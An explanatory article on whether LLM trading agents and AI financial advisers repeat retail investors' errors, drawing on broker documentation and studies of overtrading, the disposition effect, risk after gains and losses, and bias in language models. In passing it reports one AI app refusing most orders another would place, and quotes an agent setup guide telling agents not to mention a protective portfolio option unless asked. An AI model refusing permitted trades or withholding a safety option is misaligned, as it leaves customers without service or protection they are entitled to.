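# Will LLM trading and financial advice agents reproduce retail investor mistakes?

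## What are LLM trading agents and AI financial advisers?

A large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained on text to produce text. An LLM trading agent is an LLM connected to market data and a trading account. It decides on trades and places them with little or no human approval. An AI financial adviser uses the same kind of model to tell people what to do with their money. Both differ from robo-advisers, which are older automated investment services that follow fixed rules. A robo-adviser typically puts a client into a ready-made mix of funds and rebalances it on a schedule. An LLM can take almost any request in plain English, and it may give different answers to the same request.

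The customers are mostly retail investors, individuals who invest their own money. As a group they trade too often, sell their winners while keeping their losers, and change how much risk they take after gains and losses. Software that trades for them might avoid these habits or repeat them.

### How an agent places a trade

An LLM only receives and returns text, so it needs other software to place a trade. A trading agent's prompt, the text the model receives, contains the user's instructions, data about the account, and descriptions of "tools", which are functions the model can call by writing a request in a set format. *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the American online broker Robinhood, lists a typical set. One tool returns the account's total value and buying power, another returns current prices and the previous close for up to 20 stocks, and a third returns open positions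 with their cost basis, meaning what the customer paid. Other tools simulate an order and return warnings, place an order, cancel it, or report its status.

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* offers a sample instruction: buy $100 of a share, with the placeholder name ROAR, every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. With invented prices, one pass through the loop runs like this:

1. The software sends the model the instruction, the list of tools and a record of earlier turns.
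2. The model writes a request for ROAR's price. The software passes the request to the broker and adds the reply to the text: $48.90 now, $50 at the previous close.
3. The model reads the reply, works out a fall of 2.2% and concludes that the rule applies.
4. The model writes a request to buy $100 of ROAR. If the customer has asked to approve trades, the order waits for a yes. Otherwise it goes straight to the broker.
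5. The broker's answer (filled, pending or rejected) joins the text that the model reads on its next turn.

Only text carries over from one turn to the next. A model can take last week's purchase of ROAR into account only if the list of positions or a stored note includes it, so what the software displays matters a good deal. Selling winners and keeping losers is measured against the purchase price, which Robinhood's positions tool shows the model.

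The operating layer is everything around the model that shapes its trades: settings, prompt template, displayed data, order types and limits. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees who tested the company's agent, describes the product as an LLM together with tools, skills and memory. Testers could schedule tasks to run as often as every minute. Small differences in this layer can change what happens to an order. When Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, tested assistants connected to its platform, Claude on the web previewed an order and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed it in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that the web version would place.

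The same loop can also run on pretend money at live market prices, which is called paper trading. Robinhood warned its testers in their contract that they were not paper trading, and that any gains, losses and taxes would be real and their own.

### Who decides, and who bears the loss

In the simplest case, someone asks a general chatbot such as ChatGPT whether to buy a fund. They then make the decision and place the order themselves, and they bear all of any loss.

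Using AI for help with investing is already common among younger investors in Britain. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, published in August 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, reports a survey of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within 12 months. The FCA ran the survey on 24 July through the research platform Attest. Four in five respondents had used AI for help with investing, and around two-thirds did so occasionally or regularly. More respondents trusted AI tools (56%) than television and radio (47%) or social media influencers (29%).

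Many overestimated their protection, with 44% believing that AI-generated financial information is regulated and 32% expecting compensation from one of Britain's two official schemes if AI advice went wrong. General-purpose chatbots are outside the FCA's remit, though a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it.

The survey is weaker evidence on how many people would act on a chatbot's output alone. The FCA's announcement summarises the answers without printing the questions, and reports that 38% believe it is "fine to make an investment decision based solely on the outputs of AI". Fewer people may actually do this than consider it acceptable. In the same sample, 86% understood the need to check an AI's sources, and 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information. With 666 respondents, each figure would have a margin of error of up to about four percentage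 points even if the sample were perfectly random.

A licensed firm's AI adviser looks similar to a chatbot on the screen, but a registered adviser owes its clients duties that a chatbot's maker may not. One example is Coinbase Advisor, an assistant inside the exchange's app. The Coinbase subsidiary that offers it is registered with both the Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Futures Association, the industry body that oversees American derivatives advisers. The assistant makes recommendations, and the client decides whether to follow them. The client still loses money if the market falls, but may have a claim if the advice was bad.

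A user who connects their own agent to a brokerage account sets the aim and the limits. The model then picks the trades, or proposes them if the user has kept the right of approval. The user bears the losses, and the brokers say so directly. *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for its agents, tells customers that they assume all risk for the orders an agent places, and that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. Coinbase calls the user "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising trades. It is less clear whether such terms settle the legal question. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports Robinhood's view that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend.

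In an autonomous fund or fleet, an operator writes a mandate and supplies the money, and one or more agents trade under it without anyone approving individual orders. Losses fall on whoever put up the capital, which may be the operator or outside investors with no say in the design. Hobby versions already exist. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers are pitting different agents against each other to compare their performance.

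### What brokers offered in late 2026

Most of these products are less than a year old. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the first of the recent American launches to 31 March 2026, when the broker Public began rolling out its agents. On 27 May, Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other services. Coinbase for Agents launched on 11 June with cryptocurrency and derivatives (contracts, such as futures, whose value follows the price of something else) and has since added US shares. On 25 August, the Munich bank Scalable Capital (2026) announced that its more than one million customers could connect assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to their accounts.

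All of these required some setup. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced an agent that runs inside its own app and needs no linking. The customer names it, opens a separate account for it and chooses a model. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the options were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A feature called Loops, which runs standing instructions around the clock, was to follow.

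The three companies let users set rather different limits.

| | Robinhood | Coinbase for Agents | Scalable Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money within the agent's reach | Only what the customer puts into a dedicated account | A separate portfolio if the customer creates one, otherwise the main account | The connected account; deposits and withdrawals only by the customer |
| Cap on trading | A limit on how much the agent trades at a time, according to Roberts | A maximum per order and per rolling 24 hours; no cap unless the user sets one | None listed; the user chooses read-only, restricted or full access |
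| Approval of each trade | On by default in the in-app agent; the customer can switch it off | Varies with the AI app | Customer approves before execution |
| Stopping the agent | Disconnect at any time | Revoke access, or set the limit to zero | Deactivate at any time |

Coinbase's caps are the most exact, since its servers enforce them and no prompt can change them. But they do not apply to closing a position, or to conversions and transfers between a user's own portfolios. The separate portfolio works only for cryptocurrency bought outright, so an agent that trades US futures does so from the customer's default portfolio. A separate portfolio would be most useful for futures because they allow leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money staked on it. At ten times leverage, a 10% fall in price wipes out the stake. Coinbase's documentation urges people to create a separate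 portfolio before they connect an agent, but its setup guide for agents instructs them to explain the option only if the user asks: "Don't bring this up otherwise."

Robinhood's dedicated account protects the rest of a customer's savings, although a connected outside agent can still read the balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The dedicated account does little to limit how the agent trades within it. Coinbase's daily cap limits trading more directly, but a high cap still allows heavy trading. For example, a cap of $1,000 a day on a $10,000 account permits orders worth more than 36 times the account's value in a year.

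Requiring customers to approve each trade is a stronger check, provided they read what they approve. Scalable Capital also requires customers to explicitly confirm the cost information before every securities transaction. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the assistant only drafts a trade instruction and the customer opens a separate tab to review and submit it. Under the definition used here, that assistant is closer to an adviser than to a trading agent.

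It is hard to tell from what the companies publish how much these agents trade. Robinhood says that customers have opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts, roughly one for every 200 of its 29 million customers. It says in its announcement that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes this as "transacting", but tool uses include price lookups, so the figure doesn't show how many trades the agents make. The Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers appear to use the accounts mainly for research.

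Robinhood has a commercial interest in the answer. It charges no commission on shares, yet customers' trading brought in most of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, The Information notes. Customers still pay to trade, mainly through the gap between the buying price and the lower selling price. Traders quote such costs in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A gap of 10 basis points costs someone $10 if they buy $10,000 of shares and immediately sell them. Robinhood also sells data services to go with its agents, for $5 to $30 a month after a free trial. On a $10,000 account, $30 a month is 3.6% a year, which a strategy has to earn back before it makes a profit.

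### Same mistakes, different ones, or none

Any comparison between agents' mistakes and people's has to rest on patterns in the trading record, because even a sensible portfolio can lose money. Agents make the *same* mistakes if, by the measures researchers use for human investors, they trade so much that they earn less than they would by trading less, sell winning investments more readily than losing ones, or change how much risk they take because of recent gains or losses. They make *different* mistakes if those patterns are weak or absent and they lose money through other errors. For instance, Coinbase found that weaker models sometimes order the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars when the user wanted it priced in a dollar-backed digital coin. The answer is *none* if neither kind of error costs the customer a measurable amount.

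The user's instructions complicate all three answers. When Robinhood first opened to agents in May, the strategies it suggested included buying shares that have fallen unusually far and selling them once they recover (Robinhood, 2026). An agent that follows this rule will sell the shares that rise and hold those that keep falling. Its trading record will look just like the human mistake, even if the model itself has no tendency to make it.

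## Which mistakes do retail investors make, and what do they cost?

Most of what economists know about retail investors' mistakes comes from brokerage records, which list every purchase and sale in thousands of accounts. These records reliably show how much people trade and which holdings they sell. Evidence on how much risk people take after a gain or a loss comes mostly from experiments with gambles, and the results conflict.

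### Trading too much

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Barber and Odean followed 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year over that period, while the average household earned 16.4% and sold and replaced about 75% of its portfolio each year. The fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4% a year. Over six years, $10,000 would grow to about $26,900 at the market's rate, $24,900 at the average household's and $19,100 at that of the households that traded most.

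Frequent trading can lower returns through costs and bad choices. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) attributes most of the losses at the American broker to costs. But private investors also tend to buy shares that then do poorly and sell shares that then do well, so free trading would have prevented only some of the losses.

The same paper has much better data on Taiwan, where the stock exchange supplied every transaction from 1992 to 2006 with a code for each trader. In an average year, about 450,000 people bought and sold the same share within a day, and their day trading made up 17% of the exchange's volume. About 277,000 of them day traded more than roughly $20,000 a year. Only about 20% of that group earned positive abnormal returns (returns above what the market's movement would explain) after commissions and tax.

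Some of those winners were just lucky, so Barber and colleagues ranked day traders by one year's results and checked how they did the next year. Only the best 4,000 or so, fewer than 1%, went on to make reliable profits after costs. The top 500 earned 37.9 basis points a day. Traders with a record of losses went on to lose 28.9 basis points a day, and would have lost 11.5 even without commissions or tax.

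The usual explanation for excessive trading is that investors are overconfident and overestimate how accurate their information is. *Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence. At the American broker, women traded less than men and lost less of their return to trading, which fits psychologists' finding that women are less overconfident about finance. In another study, investors whose survey answers showed more overconfidence also traded more. But some people seem to trade for entertainment. Finns with more speeding tickets trade more, and share trading in Taiwan fell by about a quarter after the country introduced a national lottery.

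A rival theory is that people trade to learn whether they are good at it. They expect to lose at first, to quit if they lack skill, and to earn enough if they have it to justify the attempt. For someone with no special reason to believe in their own skill, this gamble makes sense only if skilled traders' total gains exceed unskilled traders' total losses. Suppose 100 people take up day trading every year. Ninety-five have no skill, lose $1 each and quit after a year, while the other five each earn $1 a year for ten years. Together, each year's newcomers can expect to make $50 and lose $95, so trying doesn't make sense. If the skilled traders each earned $3 a year, the group would come out $55 ahead and it would.

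In a stable market, the same sum also gives the combined profit of all day traders in a single year, because in that year 95 beginners lose $1 each while 50 skilled traders from ten successive intakes make money. Researchers can therefore test the theory against annual totals. In Taiwan, day traders as a group lost money after fees in all 15 years.

Many day traders also kept going after losing money. Among people who had day traded on at least 50 days, those who had lost money had a 95.3% chance of doing so again within 12 months, compared with 96.4% for those who had made money. People did learn something, since more than three-quarters of day traders quit within two years and those who lost money were more likely to quit. But on an average day, 97% of the people day trading could expect to lose, based on how others with similar experience and past results had done. They may have started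 out too optimistic or been slow to learn from their losses, but the trading records can't show which.

Bonaparte and Cooper (2019) dispute that overconfidence explains the American figures. They built a model of rational households that pay a cost whenever they adjust their portfolios, and it reproduced the pattern of high turnover and low net returns. Adding irrational beliefs did not improve the fit. The American pattern alone is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, although households that traded heavily still earned less. The model does not fit well with the behavior of experienced, losing traders in Taiwan, who kept placing short-term bets despite months of poor results.

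### Selling winners and keeping losers

The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell their winning shares and keep their losing ones. *Disposition Effect* (Kaustia, 2018) traces the name to a dispute over a study of 2,500 American brokerage customers between 1964 and 1970. The study found that the customers' completed trades beat the market by 5% a year and that about 60% of those trades made a profit, results that even the best professionals struggle to match. In 1985 the economists Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman pointed out that the study had counted only shares the customers had sold. If people sell their winners and keep their losers, their completed trades will look better than their investments as a whole. Shefrin and Statman's own evidence was inconclusive, as a discussant said at the time.

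Terrance Odean produced a proper test in 1998, using 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Each time an investor sold something, he compared every holding with its purchase price and sorted it into one of four groups: sold at a gain, sold at a loss, kept at a gain, or kept at a loss. Gains and losses on shares that the investor keeps are called paper gains and losses. He then calculated the proportion of gains realised (PGR) and the proportion of losses realised (PLR):

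PGR = realised gains ÷ (realised gains + paper gains)

PLR = realised losses ÷ (realised losses + paper losses)

Suppose an investor holds six winning stocks and four losing ones, and sells two winners and one loser. The proportion of gains realized (PGR) is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, and the proportion of losses realized (PLR) is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. The difference, about 8 percentage points, is the disposition effect. If the investor had sold three winners and two losers, both proportions would be 50% and there would be no effect, even though more winners were sold. The measure divides by the number of stocks available to sell because most holdings are winners in a rising market, so even an investor with no preference would tend to sell more winners than losers.

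Odean found that the proportion of gains realized (PGR) was 14.8% and the proportion of losses realized (PLR) was 9.8%, so investors were about one and a half times as likely to sell a gain as a loss. The gap disappeared in December, when Americans sell losing investments to cut their tax bills. A later study of almost half a million households supports the tax explanation, because selling changed in December in taxable accounts but not in tax-deferred ones.

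The losing shares that investors in Odean's study kept later returned 3.4 percentage points a year less than the winning shares they sold, a difference of $34 a year before tax on a $1,000 holding. Tax adds to the cost because selling a winner makes tax due sooner, while selling a loser can reduce the tax bill. One likely reason for the gap in returns is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for some months.

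Chen and Ren (2026), in *Corporate Transparency and the Disposition Effect*, found the same habit in more recent data from 11,323 real-money portfolios on Xueqiu, a Chinese social investment platform, between 2016 and 2023. The probability of a sale in any one observation, typically one share on one day, averaged 3.4%. It was 2.3 percentage points higher when the share was at a gain than when it was at a loss, after allowing for market conditions and how long the share had been held.

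Mazzucchelli, Zanotti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Short Exposure and Systematic Risk Exposure Drive Asymmetries*, studied about 4,600 active investors at an Italian broker from 2010 to 2018 and found an average gap between PGR and PLR of 20 percentage points, four times the gap Odean found. The size of the gap depends on how many stocks people hold and how researchers average across accounts, so this doesn't mean the Italian investors were four times as biased. For example, an investor who sells their only winning stock has a PGR of 100%, while one who sells one of twenty winning stocks has a PGR of 5%. Comparing the direction of the gap across studies is therefore safer than comparing its size.

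Researchers also disagree about whether the disposition effect is stronger or weaker when an investor's whole portfolio is down. In the Italian data it was weaker. Chen and Ren cite a 2024 study that found a strong effect in losing portfolios and a much weaker one in winning portfolios.

Kaustia cites a study in which about 20% of investors sold losers more readily than winners, the reverse of the usual pattern. Finnish financial institutions sold winners more readily, but Taiwanese mutual funds did not. Private investors seem to lose this tendency when they own funds instead of individual shares. Experience reduces it only slowly. One estimate implies that after ten years of trading, the median investor would still be almost twice as likely to sell a gain as a loss.

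Selling winners can also be sensible. An investor who wants no share to exceed a tenth of the portfolio has to trim the ones that rise. Odean excluded partial sales, which is how people usually trim, to allow for this and got essentially the same result. Tax is normally a reason to sell losers first. The American wash-sale rule can justify keeping some losers, because it penalises investors who buy back much the same security within 30 days, but tax gives no general reason to sell winners.

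Expected reversal is harder to rule out. Someone who thinks prices tend to return to an earlier level will sell shares that have risen and wait for those that have fallen to recover. The dip-buying strategy that Robinhood suggested for agents rests on this idea. If it explained most people's behaviour, they would be more inclined to sell a loss-making share after its price had recently risen. Kaustia tested this in 2010 and found that they were less inclined to. The trades in any single account may still reflect such a strategy, though.

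### Why the purchase price matters to people

People care about what they paid for a share, even though it has no bearing on the share's future price. The standard explanation begins with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point and give little weight to their total wealth. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which is known as loss aversion. Each additional dollar gained or lost also matters less to them than the one before.

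The economist Richard Thaler described mental accounting, the habit of treating money as if it were in separate pots. Shefrin and Statman argued that investors open a new pot for each stock they buy and measure its gains and losses against the purchase price.

Suppose a share bought at $100 is equally likely to rise by $12 or fall by $10, and the investor values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus twice the square root of its size. These formulas are only convenient choices with roughly the right shape.

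- At $110, selling locks in a $10 gain, worth 3.2. Holding leads to a gain of $22, worth 4.7, or to no gain at all, for an average of 2.3. The investor sells.
- At $90, selling locks in a $10 loss, worth −6.3. Holding leads to a gain of $2, worth 1.4, or a loss of $20, worth −8.9, for an average of −3.8. The investor holds.

The share has the same prospects in both cases, and on average it gains $1. Only the comparison with $100 changes the decision.

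This account does not fit the data well. Kaustia argues that prospect theory also predicts holding on to gains, so people should become less likely to sell as the price moves further above or below what they paid. In his data, the chance of a sale jumped at zero profit, then stayed level or rose as gains grew, and changed little over a wide range of losses. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found little sign of a jump at zero. In their data, the chance of selling rose as gains or losses grew, forming a V, and they doubt that a preference for realising gains explains much.

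The evidence better supports a simpler idea, that people dislike admitting a mistake. New managers of American mutual funds tend to sell the losing shares that their predecessors kept, even when other funds still hold them. Both managers face the same paper losses, but only the predecessor chose the shares. The funds' performance then improves. The causes of the selling pattern remain unsettled, but researchers broadly agree that it exists.

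### Risk after gains and losses

In 1990 Thaler and Eric Johnson reported how people gamble after winning or losing. *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* (Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri, 2016) summarises their results. In various gambling scenarios, people who had just won were more willing to take a risk. Thaler and Johnson called this the house-money effect, after the casino's name for its own funds. Until the winnings are gone, a loss feels like a smaller win. After a loss, most people became more cautious, but they were keener to take a gamble that offered a chance to win everything back, which is the break-even effect.

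A variant of prospect theory can produce both effects. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, use one without the curvature. An ordinary loss simply counts for more than a gain of the same size, but a loss that only eats into earlier winnings counts at the normal rate. A gain that makes up for an earlier loss counts at the higher rate. With losses counting double, the same even bet of winning $12 or losing $10 works out like this:

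- With no earlier result, the bet is worth half of 12 minus half of 20, or −4. The person refuses.
- When the person is $10 ahead, losing only uses up the winnings. The bet is worth half of 12 minus half of 10, or +1, and the person accepts.
- When the person is $10 behind, the first $10 of a win cancels the earlier loss and counts double. The bet is worth half of 22 minus half of 20, again +1, and the person accepts.

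But once the person cashes out, by collecting the winnings or paying the loss, the mental account closes. The next bet starts from zero, and the answer is −4 again.

Some earlier studies found that people take more risk after losing, and others found that they take less. *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) reconciled these findings with experiments in which people took more risk while a loss was still on paper and less once they had realised it.

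Merkle and colleagues repeated his main experiment with 203 people in Mannheim. Each participant received an envelope containing €8 and could stake up to €2 on each of four throws of a die. One of the six numbers paid seven times the stake, and participants lost their stake if any other number came up. After the third throw, half of the participants physically handed back what they had lost or received what they had won. The others only saw their running total on a screen.

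Among people who had lost all three throws, those who settled up cut their next stake by 12 cents, while those who hadn't raised it by 4 cents. This 16-cent difference was smaller than the 38 cents in the original and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The result for gains, which Imas had not analysed, was clearer. People with winnings still on paper raised their stakes by 13 cents, while those who had cashed out cut theirs by 9 cents. Those with paper winnings almost never staked more than they had won, as the house-money idea predicts.

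In two further experiments, the researchers replaced the long-shot die with a bet that offered even chances and one that usually won a little but occasionally lost a lot. Settling up made no significant difference with either bet. They point out that most ordinary investments are less like a lottery ticket than the die was, so the effect may matter more for someone buying speculative small shares than for someone with an index fund. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference between paper and realised results when large losses were rare but possible. In both cases, people took more risk after gains and less after losses.

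Other studies found the opposite of the house-money effect. Schneider and colleagues asked students to choose between riskier and safer hypothetical gambles. Some students also saw many gambles in which they could only gain, and others saw many in which they could only lose. Students who saw the gain-only gambles took less risk on the ordinary ones, and those who saw the loss-only gambles took more.

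Some evidence from casinos, the best-known setting for the effect, also points the other way. *Do casinos pay their customers to become risk-averse?* (Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck, 2016) studied 917 customers gambling with real money. Those who received free play at the entrance placed lower average wagers than the others and lost less of their own money. Free play is a gift, so the study does not directly test how people behave after winning a bet, but it is evidence against the broader claim that people are careless with money they didn't earn.

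Evidence from professional traders is also inconsistent. Merkle and colleagues cite one study in which futures traders took less risk in the afternoon after a profitable morning, and another, in a similar setting, with the opposite result. The break-even effect has some support outside the laboratory. *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* reports that experienced poker players typically play less cautiously after losing a big pot.

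The cost of this third mistake is also hard to estimate, because these experiments measure how much people stake, and a larger stake on a favourable bet raises the expected return. The harm comes when people take risks they would otherwise have turned down, especially with leverage.

### Opposite predictions after a gain

The disposition effect and the house-money effect conflict most directly when a holding has gone up. In the first worked example, the investor who is $10 ahead sells, while in the second, someone $10 ahead accepts the same gamble, which for a shareholder means keeping the stock. Both calculations use loss aversion and a reference point, but they treat money already won differently.

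The same account can still show both effects. An investor might sell a winning share quickly and then put a larger sum into something riskier. PGR and PLR would reflect the sale, but only the size and volatility of the new position would show the change in risk. The experiments suggest, however, that the sale itself may close the mental account and make the investor more cautious about the next purchase.

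An LLM agent could therefore seem human-like whether it reduces its risk after a good week, like the students surrounded by gains, or raises it, like Thaler and Johnson's gamblers. Unless researchers say in advance which pattern they are looking for, and whether the gain is realised or on paper, they could call almost any change in behaviour human-like. Paper losses make a clearer test, because keeping a losing share and gambling to break even both leave the investor exposed to further losses.

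## Why might a language model copy these mistakes, or avoid them?

People may hold on to shares that have fallen because they hate to lose or to admit a mistake. An LLM has no money of its own at stake, so if it trades the same way, the cause is probably in its training text, the user's instructions, or the rest of the prompt.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that models learn these mistakes from human writing. They are trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, including forum posts and news stories about people who took a quick profit or waited for a bad share to recover. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) suggests that models probably absorb human habits of thought from such data. Later training could strengthen those habits, since reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favours the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If models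 mainly pick up these mistakes from people, they should make them without being prompted to, and in the same direction as people do.

But human writing also warns against these mistakes. Investment guides tell readers to trade less and to ignore what they paid for a share. A model that follows this advice should avoid the mistakes, at least when the problem looks like a textbook example.

A model might also imitate whichever kind of investor the prompt describes. If so, it would trade cautiously when prompted as a pensioner and rashly when prompted as a day trader, and asking it for rational decisions should remove most of the mistakes.

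Finally, earlier text in the prompt could affect a model's next choice even if it contains no instructions. Given the same instructions, a model might trade differently after reading a news story, its own forecast or a list of last week's losses. An agent that runs for months would be especially susceptible, because its prompt may fill up with its own past trades.

A single human-like trade fits all four explanations. An agent that sells a winning position may be imitating investors, following a rule about taking profits, or carrying out a plan from its own notes. Researchers have to change one factor at a time to tell the explanations apart.

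### Human-like preferences, better beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases. Six questions were about preferences, such as which gamble to take, and ten were about beliefs, such as how likely something is. The researchers tested three models from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families: a large one, a smaller one of roughly the same generation and an older one. They generally collected 100 answers per question from each model and sorted them into rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) and other.

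One of the preference questions relates directly to the habit of keeping losing investments. In one version, someone receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the other, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both versions: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second, much like the investor who sells at $110 and holds at $90. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choices every time. Llama 3 70B always took the certain amount in both versions.

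The large models did much better on the questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Two of the ten tested overconfidence, the usual explanation for overtrading. Claude and Gemini passed both, GPT-4's answers to one were split almost evenly, and Llama's answers to both were overconfident.

The answers of newer and larger models shifted in opposite directions on the two kinds of question. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers, after adjusting for differences between model families.

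| Comparison | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences: newer against older models | −23 | +27 |
| Preferences: larger against smaller models | −33 | +22 (could be chance) |
| Beliefs: newer against older models | +41 | −33 |
| Beliefs: larger against smaller models | +24 | −16 |

Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF pulls models towards human preferences, while more data and computing power help them answer probability questions correctly. They did not test either idea, and since all 12 models had some RLHF, comparing them cannot isolate its effect. The models' answers could also depend on how well-known questions are discussed in print. A book that reprints a probability puzzle usually gives the correct answer, whereas an account of the $1,000 gamble may focus on what most people chose. A model that had learned from both would solve the puzzle correctly but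 choose as most people do in the gamble, so models could be both inheriting human mistakes and repeating textbook advice.

The researchers also gave the six models that could read charts two tasks closer to investing. In one, they forecast a random series in which each value keeps a fixed share of the previous one and adds noise. If that share is 20% and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10. People tend to guess too high, because they expect too much of the latest value to last. The smaller models made this mistake. The large ones mostly avoided it when forecasting one step ahead, but made it when forecasting five steps ahead. They also made it one step ahead once the researchers had described the formula behind the series, though that description had made no difference to people's forecasts.

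In the other task, models saw 1,000 share-price charts and decided how much to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching days on a chart were good ones. Claude 3 Opus was the only model that did the same. The large GPT and Gemini models invested slightly less in such charts, though this tendency was weaker than in their smaller versions. Bini and colleagues' estimates therefore support a weaker claim than the one they report, which is that larger models were more human-like in this task too.

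### Asking for rational decisions

Models don't seem to make these mistakes simply because they are playing a role, since changing the role had only small effects on their answers. Bini and colleagues added one sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, meaning that it weights the value of each possible level of final wealth by its probability. Rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs, and the second increase was only weakly significant. A sentence casting the model as a real-world retail investor lowered rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on beliefs. By comparison, more than half of a large model's answers to a preference question were often human-like.

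On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, a longer prompt with a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility did no better than the single sentence. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20. The researchers attribute this to information overload. The summary may also have served as an example to copy, which would be an effect of context. Either way, a developer who pastes a list of investor biases into an agent's prompt should test whether it makes the agent's decisions worse.

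*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research in which models followed their assigned personas inconsistently or fell into stereotypes. A model that trades badly when prompted to act as a retail investor may therefore be imitating a stereotype of one.

### Irrelevant pictures and stated reasons

The clearest evidence for context comes from Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, who tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Each round of the experiment had three steps:

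1. The model looked at a picture, such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described what it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the picture had nothing to do with the investment.
2. The model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10.
3. The model saw the stock's result and estimated the probability that the stock was "good". A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%.

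The type of stock stayed the same for six rounds, so the model could learn from the results. The stock was equally likely to be good or bad at the start. One gain raises the probability that it is good to 75%, and two gains raise it to 90%. A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so if the probability of a good stock is *p*, the expected return is 10*p* − 5 dollars. This is more than the bond's $3 only when *p* is above 80%, so a model trying to earn the most should stay with the bond after one gain and buy the stock after two.

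The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the gloomiest pictures and about 52% of the time after the happiest. After allowing for other influences, Zheng finds a rise of 1.68 percentage points for each tenth of the pictures, and multiplies by ten to get an effect of 16.8 points. Only nine steps separate the gloomiest tenth from the happiest, so about 15 points is a fairer figure. But the probabilities the models stated averaged about 50% whatever the picture, close to the correct values.

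The model's written response to a picture seems to have mattered more than the picture itself. When it responded to the same image with a happier recollection, it more often went on to buy the stock. Even when Zheng told the models to base their choices only on their stated probabilities, their choices departed from what those probabilities implied.

The contrast between forecasts and choices is probably less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The model made its choice right after seeing the picture, but was asked for a probability only after it had seen the stock's result. When Zheng moved the probability question next to the picture, the pictures slightly shifted the probabilities too. The models' choices were also inconsistent with their stated probabilities when there were no pictures, so the pictures can't explain the whole gap.

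Still, an agent's log can contain an accurate forecast next to a trade that doesn't follow from it, so checking only the forecast can miss the mistake. Ouyang and Sui found a much closer link between forecasts and trades in simulated markets, perhaps because their agents wrote their reasoning, forecasts and orders in a single response. Even then, a model can write a consistent explanation that leaves out something that influenced the decision. A better test is to run the same decision many times, with and without a change to one irrelevant detail, and compare the number of trades.

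Zheng also provides some of the most direct evidence that training text affects risk-taking. He fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o mini on invented financial news. The copy trained on good news then chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the copy trained on bad news. Invented restaurant reviews had a smaller effect, 51% against 42%. These results support a broad version of inheritance, in which the mood of the training text carries over into decisions. They are not evidence that models imitate investors, because restaurant reviews contain no trades and still had an effect.

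### Prices in simulated markets

Researchers use simulated markets to test whether models will overpay for something in the hope of reselling it for more. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) had 20 copies of a model trade shares with one another for 30 periods. Each period, a share paid 0.7 units of cash on average and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14 units. The researchers bought back every share at that price at the end.

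People tend to produce bubbles in this kind of market. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically about 21 units away from 14. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the gap was less than 1. Grok-2 agents produced a modest bubble and a crash, prices among GPT-3.5 agents kept rising, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents traded well below 14 before prices recovered. When six models traded in the same market, one market out of three had a bubble.

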